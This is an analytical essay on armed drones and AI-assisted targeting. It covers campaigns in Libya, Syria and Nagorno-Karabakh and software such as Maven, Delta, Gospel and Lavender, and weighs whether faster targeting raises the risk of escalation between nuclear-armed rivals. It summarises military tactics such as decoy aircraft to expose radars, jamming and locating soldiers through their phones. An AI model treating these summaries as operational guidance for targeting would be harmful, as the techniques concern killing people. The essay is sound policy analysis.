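In November 2019 Turkey sent two batteries of anti-aircraft missiles and a jamming system called KORAL. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones while KORAL jammed his air-defence radars, so the TB2s could fly again. In May 2020 Haftar's crews began switching off their radars and aiming with cameras. They shot down several more drones, but too late to save his siege of Tripoli, which collapsed in June.

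Tripoli's forces lost 22 of their 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Losing that share of a manned air force would be a catastrophe, but the drones cost $5 million each, about $110 million in total, or roughly the price of one modern fighter, and no pilots died in them. A side that can accept such losses may keep attacking defences that would deter it from sending manned aircraft.

The Syrian campaign was shorter. In late February 2020, after an air strike killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers in Idlib, a rebel-held province on Turkey's border, Turkey attacked the Syrian army with drones, artillery and KORAL jammers. Calcara and colleagues estimate that Turkey had about 20 drones there. Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, and the drones either attacked them or passed their coordinates to the artillery. Syria shot down ten drones in a few days. Turkey found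 Syrian soldiers less easily once they stopped using their phones and sent orders on paper.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous enclave inside Azerbaijan, had been under Armenian control since the 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days. It reported that 2,783 of its soldiers were killed, and Armenia's health ministry reported at least 2,718 dead, according to AP.

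Azerbaijan fitted about 60 Antonov An-2s, Soviet-era biplanes, with remote controls and flew some of them towards the front to make the Armenian air defences reveal their positions. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Azerbaijan located the radars by their signals, then attacked them with loitering munitions and radar-homing missiles. Turkish equipment jammed many of the radars that survived. In *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, the Israeli missile-defence engineer Rubin (2020) thought this jamming might have been the key to Azerbaijan's victory.

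Most of the other Armenian air defense systems could not reach the TB2 drones. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* explains that the drones flew too high for the older Soviet models, while the long-range S-300 was not designed to shoot down drones and came under attack early. The systems also shared little data, so a crew that saw a drone often could not pass its position to a crew that could hit it. The more modern Buk and Tor systems arrived late and in small numbers, and a Russian jammer disrupted the drones for only four days.

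Oryx (2020), a group of analysts who count only the losses they can see in photographs or video, recorded these totals, which include captured, damaged and abandoned equipment:

| | Armenia | Captured from Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,676 | 796 | 243 |
| Tanks | 255 | 103 | 62 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 48 | 72 |
| Towed guns | 250 | 102 | 0 |
| Rocket launchers | 84 | 8 | 2 |
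| Anti-aircraft missile systems | 39 | 5 | 1 |
| Radars | 18 | 4 | 0 |

Oryx credits TB2s with 19 of the 39 anti-aircraft systems. All 19 were short-range Osas and Strela-10s that could not reach the drones. Loitering munitions destroyed 11, including four pieces of S-300 equipment and both of the Tors. Azerbaijan lost two TB2s and 11 of the biplanes, which Oryx leaves out of its total. Armenia also had decoys, and Azerbaijan used loitering munitions against two imitation Osas.

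The photographs also help check official claims. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed that his forces had destroyed seven S-300 launchers and two guidance stations, and Oryx could confirm five of the launchers and both stations. But according to Small Wars Journal, Azerbaijan had claimed 39 air-defence systems after six days, as many as Oryx could confirm for the whole war. Oryx's figures are minimums, because not every wreck is photographed.

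Azerbaijan won the war with ground troops as well as drones. Nearly half of the Armenian items on the list were captured, so ground troops must have reached them. Drones probably helped those troops, since by the third week strikes far behind the front had left Armenian units short of ammunition and reinforcements (CACI Analyst, 2021). The decisive battle, for the hilltop city of Shusha, took place in fog that kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched through forests and ravines for five days, climbed the cliffs and fought their way in against some 2,000 defenders.

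Both sides used few ballistic missiles. CSIS suggests that they had small stocks and wanted to contain the war. Armenia fired old Scud and Tochka missiles at the Azerbaijani city of Ganja, but footage of it firing a modern Iskander appeared only on 9 November, the day before the truce. On 14 October, Azerbaijan struck missile launchers inside Armenia itself, saying that they were about to fire on its cities. Armenia replied that Azerbaijan had acted on an assumption. The strike was pre-emptive, but it came in the third week of a war that Azerbaijan had begun to regain territory, so the war is not evidence that fear of a surprise attack starts wars. It is evidence that the opening blow can matter a great deal, because the loss of its air defences in the first days exposed the rest of Armenia's army.

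### How little of this was AI

Machine learning is not known to have contributed to the results. Pilots on the ground flew the TB2s by radio link, watched the camera feed and chose the targets. The bombs followed a laser spot that the drone or a soldier on the ground held on the target. The An-2s were also remote-controlled. Jamming worked against the drones because they depended on a radio link to human operators.

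The most autonomous weapon was the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that was on sale by the 1990s. Before launch, its crew chooses a search area and loads a list of radar signals. The Harpy circles the area and dives on any signal that matches the list, without human approval. The Harop, a later model, adds a camera and a data link so that an operator can pick a target or call off the attack. The Harpy is autonomous because it matches signals to the list on its own, but this involves no learning from examples.

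UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-supplied Kargu-2 munitions in Libya could attack without a link to their operators. Their report did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode.

Homing on radar has a limit that matters for crisis stability, because missile launchers, unlike radars, can work without transmitting. Iraqi Scud crews kept radio silence before firing in 1991, and a Harpy circling overhead would not have detected them. Finding a silent vehicle takes image recognition or patient human analysts.

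A radar-seeking loitering munition can make a crisis more dangerous. A state that fears attack wants its radars on for warning, but switching them on reveals their positions to the enemy. If it switches them off, it loses that warning when it is most likely to misread events. The munition also cannot distinguish a radar protecting a supply depot from one protecting a nuclear missile base. This problem became less hypothetical when India used loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences in 2025.

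### Whether drones favour the attacker

Many commentators concluded from these wars that drones had revolutionised warfare. They argued that small, slow, low-flying aircraft are hard to detect by radar, and that cheap ones can overwhelm a defence even if many crash. They also expected drones to help weak states against strong ones and to make close combat less necessary. A German military institute judged that Germany's own forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an enemy equipped like Azerbaijan.

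Calcara and colleagues tested these claims against the same three wars, chosen partly because enthusiasts cited them most. If drones favoured the attacker, at least one of three things should have happened: few drones were lost over enemy territory, they hit targets that air defences protected, or they regularly destroyed those defences. The researchers argue that success depended instead on whether the defenders had modern, connected systems and crews who knew how to hide.

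Their best evidence is that results varied within each war. In Libya, the same model of drone failed against Pantsirs but succeeded once Turkey had jammed the Pantsirs. In Syria, Turkey's results worsened when the other side put away its phones. Drones also tended to help the stronger side. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020 and Armenia $638 million, and Turkey also supplied Azerbaijan with equipment and expertise.

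This rebuts the claim that drones always get through, but not all of the enthusiasts' case. Karabakh meets the third condition, since Azerbaijan destroyed Armenia's air defences. Attributing that to weak defences risks circularity, because any defence that fails can then be called weak, although the changes within the Libyan and Syrian campaigns reduce this risk. Armenia's poorly connected mix of old Soviet systems is also common among regional powers. The military analyst Kofman (2020) called Karabakh more evolution than revolution, but he also noted in Russia Matters that drones give small and middle powers air power much more cheaply and are spreading faster than the defences against them.

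The war in Ukraine has since produced evidence for both camps. Ukrainian TB2s struck Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but there were almost no sightings after August, by which time at least eight had certainly gone down, according to *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) by Drone Wars, a British group that campaigns on drones. Calcara and colleagues would predict this decline once Russia organised its defences. But their study covered only drones heavier than 600 kilograms, and the drones that came to dominate the Ukrainian front are far smaller.

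Seven Ukrainian firms made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 were making 4.5 million small explosive drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Matlack and Gill (2026) expect production to reach seven million in 2026 and estimate that drones cause up to 80 per cent of casualties. Despite these numbers, the front has moved slowly, because the same drones also strike any force that gathers to attack. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones would not decide who won.

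Even if Calcara and colleagues are right, regional rivals still have reason to worry. If large drones work only after someone has broken the enemy's air defences, the side that breaks them first gains a great deal. Drones could therefore increase the advantage of striking first without making attack cheaper than defence overall. Large drones are also easy targets on the ground, as Tripoli's forces learned in 2019. In March 2026 an Iranian ballistic missile destroyed an Italian Reaper, a US-made armed drone, at an air base in Kuwait. A state that relies on a few large drones at known airfields has a reason to launch them early. How long a defence can last also depends on the cost of drones compared with that of the missiles that shoot them down.

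### Who owns and sells armed drones

Drone Wars listed 54 states as operating armed MALE drones in November 2026. A few entries are doubtful, because Jordan has apparently withdrawn its Chinese drones and foreigners may operate the drones in Libya and Somalia. The list leaves out one-way attack drones, so it understates how many states can strike precisely at long range.

China supplied nine of the 11 states that acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018, according to Drone Wars' *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022). Of the 11 that acquired them from 2019 to 2021, six bought from Turkey and three from China. Since the start of 2021, Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones and sold more to eight that already had them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates turned to China after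 the United States refused to sell them armed drones, and later bought Turkish models too. Crisis Group attributes Turkey's sales to prices low enough for buyers to risk losing the drones, and to Turkey's willingness to share know-how.

*The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) ranks Turkey first among drone exporters, followed by China, the United States, Iran and Israel. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports more recent figures from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms sales. In these, the United States and Iran together account for 86 per cent of military drone exports, mostly to Ukraine and Russia respectively. One likely reason for the difference is that SIPRI's figures include the one-way attack drones that Russia and Ukraine use in bulk.

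The Drone Wars list includes Israel, Iran and Pakistan but not India, although India has loitering munitions. India abandoned its own armed MALE drone in January 2024 and ordered 31 American ones that October. They are not due until 2029, and a trade dispute could still end the deal. Pakistan already has Chinese and Turkish models as well as its own.

Some buyers can use their drones sooner. Azerbaijan ordered its TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in war by the end of September. The turnaround was so fast that Drone Wars suspects Turkish contractors flew them. A rival's estimate of the military balance can therefore be out of date within a few months, and the rival may be fighting foreign contractors as well as the buyer's own forces.

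## 2022 to 2024: software that produces targets in Ukraine and Gaza

In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, people still found and chose the targets. In Ukraine from 2022 and in Gaza from 2023, software, mainly decision-support systems, took over part of that work. The best-documented systems are the American Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta, and the Israeli tools Gospel, used to target buildings, and Lavender, used to target people.

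### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to develop software that recognises vehicles and other objects in drone video. To train the software, people marked the objects in images by hand. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* reports that 150,000 images had been marked by December 2017, with a million expected by January. Google, the original partner, withdrew after its staff protested in 2018, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over.

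Palantir's Maven Smart System brings data from many sources onto one screen and runs separate tools on it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists tools for every stage of the targeting cycle, some much more automated than others.

The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* gives the example of a mobile launcher. If an Iranian writes on the messaging app Telegram that a launcher has just driven past their house, Maven can match the message with satellite data on signals from Iranian military radios. Each clue is weak alone, because the message may be wrong and the signal could come from any army vehicle. With both, an analyst might work out where to send a drone. If the launcher crew keeps radio silence, as Iraqi crews did in 1991, Maven has no radio signal to match with the message.

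Maven mainly produces a list of proposed targets, each with a suggested weapon and a confidence level that depends on the underlying data. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, specialists then choose the munitions and lawyers give advice, but the commander decides. The Economist reports that in both the American and Israeli forces a person approves every target, except in extreme cases such as air defence against many incoming missiles. Some insiders told the magazine that the growing number and pace of strikes give commanders a reason to let computers do more.

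It is unclear how much of Maven's speed comes from AI. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the work of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much of the early work with the system. The study describes the older process, from collecting data to matching munitions and seeking permission, as manual and "riddled with inefficiencies" (quoted in Army Times, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). Replacing phone calls and retyped coordinates with a shared screen would save a lot of time even without machine learning. The Economist says that the American and Israeli software has used AI only to a limited extent so far. Anthropic's language model Claude does some work inside Maven, but it does not identify objects in images.

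Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. A May 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five US commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO also uses it.

### Ukraine's battlefield software

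The United States has used Maven to help Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine also has its own system, Delta, which began as a volunteer project. Delta is essentially a shared digital map on which drone crews, observers and analysts mark Russian vehicles and positions. Units along the front can see the same map on a laptop or tablet. Civilians can report sightings through a government chatbot. Delta mainly provides a recent position for each target, and the commander of a unit within range decides whether to fire.

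*Force Multipliers* (Rajpurohit 2026) cites Delta as an example of AI targeting. That label fits the software that picks out vehicles in drone video better than it fits the map, which would be useful even if people entered every mark by hand.

Ukraine also used Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combined commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* credits it with a notable part in the recapture of Kherson in November 2022, because accurate and current positions of Russian troops made precise long-range strikes possible. The software's share of the success is hard to determine, because Ukraine could not have hit many of the depots and bridges in the images without the American HIMARS rocket launchers it had received that summer. The case still shows that a state with almost no reconnaissance satellites of its own can plan strikes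 far behind the front if companies and allies supply the images.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's targeting methods predate its use of AI. The Economist traces them to the 1973 war, when Soviet-made missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft and the air force began to collect data on such missiles systematically. In 2006, during a 34-day war with the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, generals complained that they had run out of targets. Military intelligence then extended the air force's method to targets of every kind. Eventually the chief of staff had a bound volume of Hamas targets at hand and could choose a target within minutes of a rocket launch from Gaza.

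Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps to fill such lists, which officers call target banks. It takes in surveillance data and suggests buildings and other structures that an armed group may be using. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that in the 2021 fighting in Gaza the machine produced 100 new targets a day, whereas staff had sometimes produced 50 in a year. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing media reports, says the targets Gospel proposes include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that Israel attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

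Lavender identifies people as potential targets. Human Rights Watch bases its technical account on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service. The presentation described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on some people whom the military already regards as militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The software learns which traits the known cases share and then scores everybody else by how closely they resemble those cases. A book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gives examples of such traits, including membership of a chat group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address.

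+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army approved it for general use after staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. From then on, the officers said, nobody had to examine the evidence behind a junior militant's score. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name to confirm that the person was a man, because Hamas's military wing has no women.

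A sample of several hundred can measure accuracy to within a few percentage points. But the result holds only for the cut-off score in use at the time, and the officers said that commanders moved the cut-off. On days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. A lower cut-off brought in police officers and civil defence workers, some of whose colleagues had been labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data. The software also wrongly flagged militants' relatives, people with the same names as militants and people who had inherited a militant's phone.

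Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", followed the phones of people on the list and alerted operators when they entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military had a tool with this function but could not confirm the technical details. The organization argues that phone location is too imprecise for such strikes, and that people in a war zone often swap phones. According to +972 Magazine's sources, bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was not inside.

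The Israeli military (IDF) rejects most of this account. Its April 2024 statement, which the Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A longer explanation from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, that the analyst must check each suggestion independently, that an intelligence officer must approve the result, and that an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military told the Washington Post that such tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

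The IDF's denial that it uses any tool to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with Unit 8200's own presentation. The IDF and the unnamed officers may both be accurate about human checks, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that outsiders could not settle the matter without access to the systems. It nevertheless treated the large number of strikes as support for the claim that people were not analysing each target thoroughly.

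### What the throughput figures measure

Most public evidence about the speed of these systems consists of a few striking comparisons.

| Claim | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 targets a day to 300, with hopes of 3,000 | A European general, in The Economist | Targets produced |
| From dozens of people working tens of hours to two minutes | A former NATO general who worked with Maven, in The Economist | Staff time on an unspecified task |
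| About 20 seconds per name | An Israeli officer, in +972 Magazine | One person's check of a Lavender target |

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, says that 20 soldiers with Maven matched the efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The soldiers did this in exercises, where they faced no enemy fire and planners knew the correct answers.

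None of these figures measures accuracy. They count every target that somebody adds to a list, even if it is not a real military object, nobody strikes it, or the strike achieves nothing. Most of the speakers had built or used the systems and were impressed by them.

A high target count can also come from less checking. If an analyst spends an hour on each target, 300 targets a day require about 38 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 300 in an hour and 40 minutes. A command that goes from ten targets a day to 300 might have better software, less thorough review or both, and the daily total doesn't show which. Army Times reports that the ultimate goal for Maven is to help a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

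The accuracy of a target list depends heavily on how rare the real targets are. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were correctly identified, about 3,700 were not. Among roughly 2.3 million residents, that is a false alarm for about one civilian in 600, which would be impressive in most uses of machine learning. Missile launchers are rarer still. If a country had 100 launchers and 200,000 lorries, a program that found 90 of the launchers but mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would list 90 launchers and 200 lorries, so fewer than a third of the entries would be correct. An attacker who fired at the whole list would waste most of its missiles, and one who counted every hit as a launcher destroyed would repeat the mistake pilots made in 1991.

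Target lists also go out of date. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians in Gaza, it was often because Hamas had left the building and families had moved in. The military rechecked its targets periodically but not often enough. Buildings change hands over months, but a launcher can leave its position in minutes, so a bank of thousands of targets contains mostly things that stay put, such as headquarters, runways and factories. Its size is a poor guide to how many launchers a state could find on the first day of a war.

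The two-minute figure is more relevant to hunting launchers, because it suggests that staff work need no longer delay a strike, although flight time and gaps in sensor coverage still would. Planners can prepare a first strike on fixed targets in peacetime, so the time saved matters more on the second and third days of a war, when a commander wants new targets to replace those already hit. Producing target lists faster also lets a government retaliate within minutes of an attack, which could strengthen deterrence but leaves less time to establish who attacked and why.

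### What became cheap

Allies paid for some of the commercial satellite pictures that the Ukrainian armed forces used, and Palantir's software combined others with intelligence. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity, the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, used public donations to buy access to a radar satellite belonging to the Finnish company ICEYE. A decade earlier, only a few governments had anything comparable. A satellite can take pictures of a place only when it passes over, so they are better for finding a depot than for following a lorry.

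The supplier can also cut off access. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images that the US had bought from the American company Maxar, then restored it within days. A state that expects to lose such images as a crisis worsens has some reason to strike before that happens.

Small drones made both surveillance and strikes cheaper. A quadcopter with a camera can watch a road until its batteries run out, and one carrying explosives costs a few hundred dollars. Their range is tens of kilometres at most, which is enough for a front line but far too short to search western Iran from Israel. They could see more along the India-Pakistan border, where some military sites lie close to the frontier.

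Object recognition became cheap because developers can take a network that has already learned to recognise shapes and textures from millions of public photographs and retrain it on a much smaller set of military ones. The network then runs on a computer small enough for a drone, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for robots and cameras that costs several hundred dollars. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can also license general-purpose AI models, since Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use.

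The last change was in guidance, where machine vision made drones less dependent on the radio link that jammers attack. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch even if the link fails. A drone can also navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the route. Other drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but its length limits the drone's range.

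### A drone that chose its own target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its own target. By October the case had become a standard example in debates about autonomous weapons, as in the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026).

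Ukrainian investigators think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that as it approached, its software looked for an object it had been trained to recognise, apparently a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone never reached its target because it failed to get round a building and exploded beside it.

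Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the six or so that flew that day was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in them. The contents were not encrypted, so experts could see stored pictures of terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone would look for and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was genuine. It said it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot trace those that pass through resellers.

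This is good evidence that Russia is using drones that can find targets without a pilot, but weaker evidence that the drone did so in this strike. The missing antenna and the radio silence would also fit a drone that flew to stored coordinates, so the evidence for autonomy comes down to the module and its code. Everyone who examined the code was working with or for Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The reporters saw two other drones that had survived largely intact, and their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS nevertheless called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

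The human operator had still chosen the petrol station, so the software had limited autonomy. Until then, widely used machine vision had only followed a target that a person had already picked. Ukraine says that Russia has tested the more autonomous kind in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea.

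A launcher that keeps radio silence is safe from the radar-homing Harpy, but a drone that recognised its shape could still find it, and the defender could not stop such a drone by jamming it. An attacker could therefore hope to gain more by striking first. But a drone with no radio link can't be called back if leaders agree to a ceasefire while it is in the air. If it mistook a nuclear missile carrier for a conventional one, no operator would be watching to notice the mistake. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which could not get past a building to reach a stationary tank, was still far from able to hunt launchers under camouflage nets.

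### What regional powers can buy, build or borrow

Regional powers can now buy much of the equipment, including drones, small computers, satellite pictures and the software to combine them. They can also build some of it themselves. Ukraine made Delta during a war, and India had its own system by 2025. What they can borrow depends on their allies, who may share finished intelligence but not the means of collecting it. Sellers and allies both gain influence over the war. RUSI reports that European governments are already trying to reduce their dependence on American defence technology. Most regional powers have less influence with suppliers than Europe does.

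Labelled data is harder to get. Maven needed 150,000 labelled images to get started, although newer networks need fewer. A state that wants to recognise its rival's launchers needs pictures of those particular launchers from above, in different seasons, under nets, in infrared and beside the lorries that resemble them. Parades and official videos show freshly painted launchers on an open road. Networks may do well on such pictures but badly in the field, because changes of context and lighting confuse them, as Airwars notes. The rival can also repaint its vehicles or build convincing decoys, and then much of the labelling has to be redone.

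According to RUSI, Israel had spent decades building one of the densest intelligence networks in any modern conflict zone in Gaza, and its aircraft flew over the territory almost without interruption because the militants had no real air defences. Even so, some of Israel's information appears to have been out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data covering 620 blocks of Gaza that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake, and the population figures matched a census about ten years old. India has no comparable access to Pakistan. Its drones would have to survive Pakistani air defences to watch a launcher for an hour, and many of the messages it would like to read travel over military networks that it may not be able to intercept. Gaza is therefore a better guide to how people behave when software gives them targets than to how well such software would find a rival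 state's missiles.

Satellites also remain scarce. Renting satellite images is cheap, but following a moving vehicle from space takes many satellites that pass in quick succession. Secure networks are expensive too. Shared maps work only if forward units can reach them, and when thousands of people use a system, each user is a possible way in for an enemy. Russian hackers have tried to steal the passwords of Delta's users. An intruder who could add false targets or remove real ones could do more harm than a jammer.

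Trained analysts may be the hardest thing to obtain, because software that proposes more targets creates more work for the people who check them. A retired colonel who led the 18th Airborne Corps's work on Maven cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the usual manpower, but those staff came from the most experienced targeting force in the world. In his book, Sariel calls people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described what happened when the army removed that bottleneck. A smaller state could buy the software in a year but would need much longer to train people who can tell when it is wrong. In the meantime, its leaders might act on long target lists that hardly anyone had checked.

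## Does machine speed make crises worse? Arguments and experiments, 2017 to 2026

Researchers began arguing about how faster targeting might widen a war well before they had a real case to study. They usually call escalation deliberate if a state intends it, inadvertent if the state acts on purpose without realising that it has crossed an enemy's red line, and accidental if the act itself is a mistake, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. In June 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argued that AI can affect nuclear escalation even if nobody puts it into nuclear weapons, because armed forces often use the same missiles, satellites and command systems for conventional and nuclear war, an overlap analysts call entanglement.

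### Less time to decide

The argument about time is that if a state can find and strike its enemy's launchers within minutes, the enemy has to decide sooner whether to disperse or fire them. Hurried people judge badly, the argument goes, so more attacks will rest on false alarms. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, support this with examples from the Cold War. Both superpowers received false reports of nuclear attack, one of them after somebody accidentally fed a training tape into the warning system. Each time, people had a chance to check, because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes.

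In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, adds that a government might fear losing a conventional war before it had time to think. The government might then pre-delegate authority to fire, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack.

The argument that machine speed makes crises worse is weakest where it links one side's targeting speed to the other side's time to decide. Faster targeting software does not shorten a missile's flight, so Pakistani leaders still have the same few minutes to decide after India launches. The software does shorten the period before a launch, when a government could once wait a day or two to see whether a crisis would pass before moving its launchers.

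Chernavskikh and Palayer think states that store warheads apart from their missiles, such as India, are less likely to fire by mistake because they take longer to launch. But Clary and Narang reported that India now keeps some missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes this less reassuring.

In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) argues that AI can worsen a crisis through confusion as well as speed. In his fictional "flash war" over Taiwan in 2030, Beijing and Washington authorise a nuclear exchange although neither has used fully autonomous weapons or deliberately broken the law of war. AI tools leave less time to reconsider and make the fighting harder to follow, and people misunderstand software that does not reason as they do. Johnson uses the story to challenge the belief that a nuclear stalemate makes smaller wars safe. But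 the story assumes that both countries have already put AI decision tools into their nuclear command networks. It shows how such a war might unfold, and Johnson says it is not a prediction.

### False confidence in a disarming strike

A government can also start a war because it trusts its targeting too much. If leaders mistake a long list of launchers with high confidence scores for a nearly complete one, they will overestimate the benefit of striking first. An enemy who cannot see the gaps in the list may fire early.

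Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest soon after a technology arrives, when users think it works better than it does. Then comes a "trust gap", in which people who have seen it fail rely on it too little, and finally a period in which expectations match performance. The trust gap is also dangerous, because staff might ignore software that has correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz offers these stages as a conceptual model and has no data from nuclear forces to test it. For hunting launchers, expectations may not come to match performance, because a state can find out how many of its rival's launchers it can destroy only by attacking them.

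Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves. Swarms put no pilots at risk, could be cheap, and can attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer think this combination gives a strong incentive to attack first. Even if an attacker doubted that a swarm could disarm its enemy, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

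Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear forces to remain relatively secure, but think smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. They also point out that AI is better at solving puzzles, where the answer lies in the data, than at reading intentions. Software might correctly detect that 12 launchers have left their garages, but it would be less able to tell whether they left to hide or to fire, because that depends on what the enemy's leaders intend.

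### Errors that look deliberate

A mistaken strike is dangerous when the victim thinks it was deliberate. For this to happen, the strike must hit something the victim values highly, and the victim must either receive no explanation or disbelieve the one it receives. Entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces makes the first condition more likely. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, fires both nuclear and conventional missiles, and an image-recognition program cannot detect which kind is loaded.

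In May 2025, rumours that India had hit a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills in Pakistan spread until India denied them. After a strike hit a school in Minab in 2026, Iranians had little reason to give their attackers the benefit of the doubt.

The record so far is fairly reassuring. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, both part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to include drones among the air attacks that might justify nuclear use, but it has not used nuclear weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, knew of no war that had begun by accident, although accidents had raised tensions many times. But Russia could lose some bombers and still be certain it could retaliate, and a state with a few dozen launchers might react differently.

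### Machines reacting to machines

The most distinctive argument is about what could happen when both sides use automated systems. Altmann and Sauer imagine two opposing swarms close to each other in a crisis. Each must react to signs of attack within a split second or risk destruction, so both sides let their swarms fire without human approval. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and the swarm fires. The other fires back, and the fighting spreads before anybody understands what started it. Neither side could have tested for this, because neither has access to the other's software.

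People who argue that machine speed makes crises worse draw their evidence from markets. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent a round, which would take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped bring down share prices in New York until automatic rules suspended trading.

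The comparison between financial markets and war is strongest on authority, because an exchange can halt trading for everyone in the market, while no one has such authority over two states at war. It is weaker on speed, because a trade takes a fraction of a second, while an attack needs weapons in range with fuel and ammunition, which run out.

The argument applies only if both sides have such systems, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge. They belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control on military robots, and they were writing about weapons that did not yet exist. Regional rivals are not publicly known to have opposing swarms that fire on their own. Their closest equivalent is a radar-homing munition such as the Harpy circling over an automated air-defence battery. That encounter could destroy the battery and waste some missiles, but people would still decide what to do next.

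### Why stability may hold

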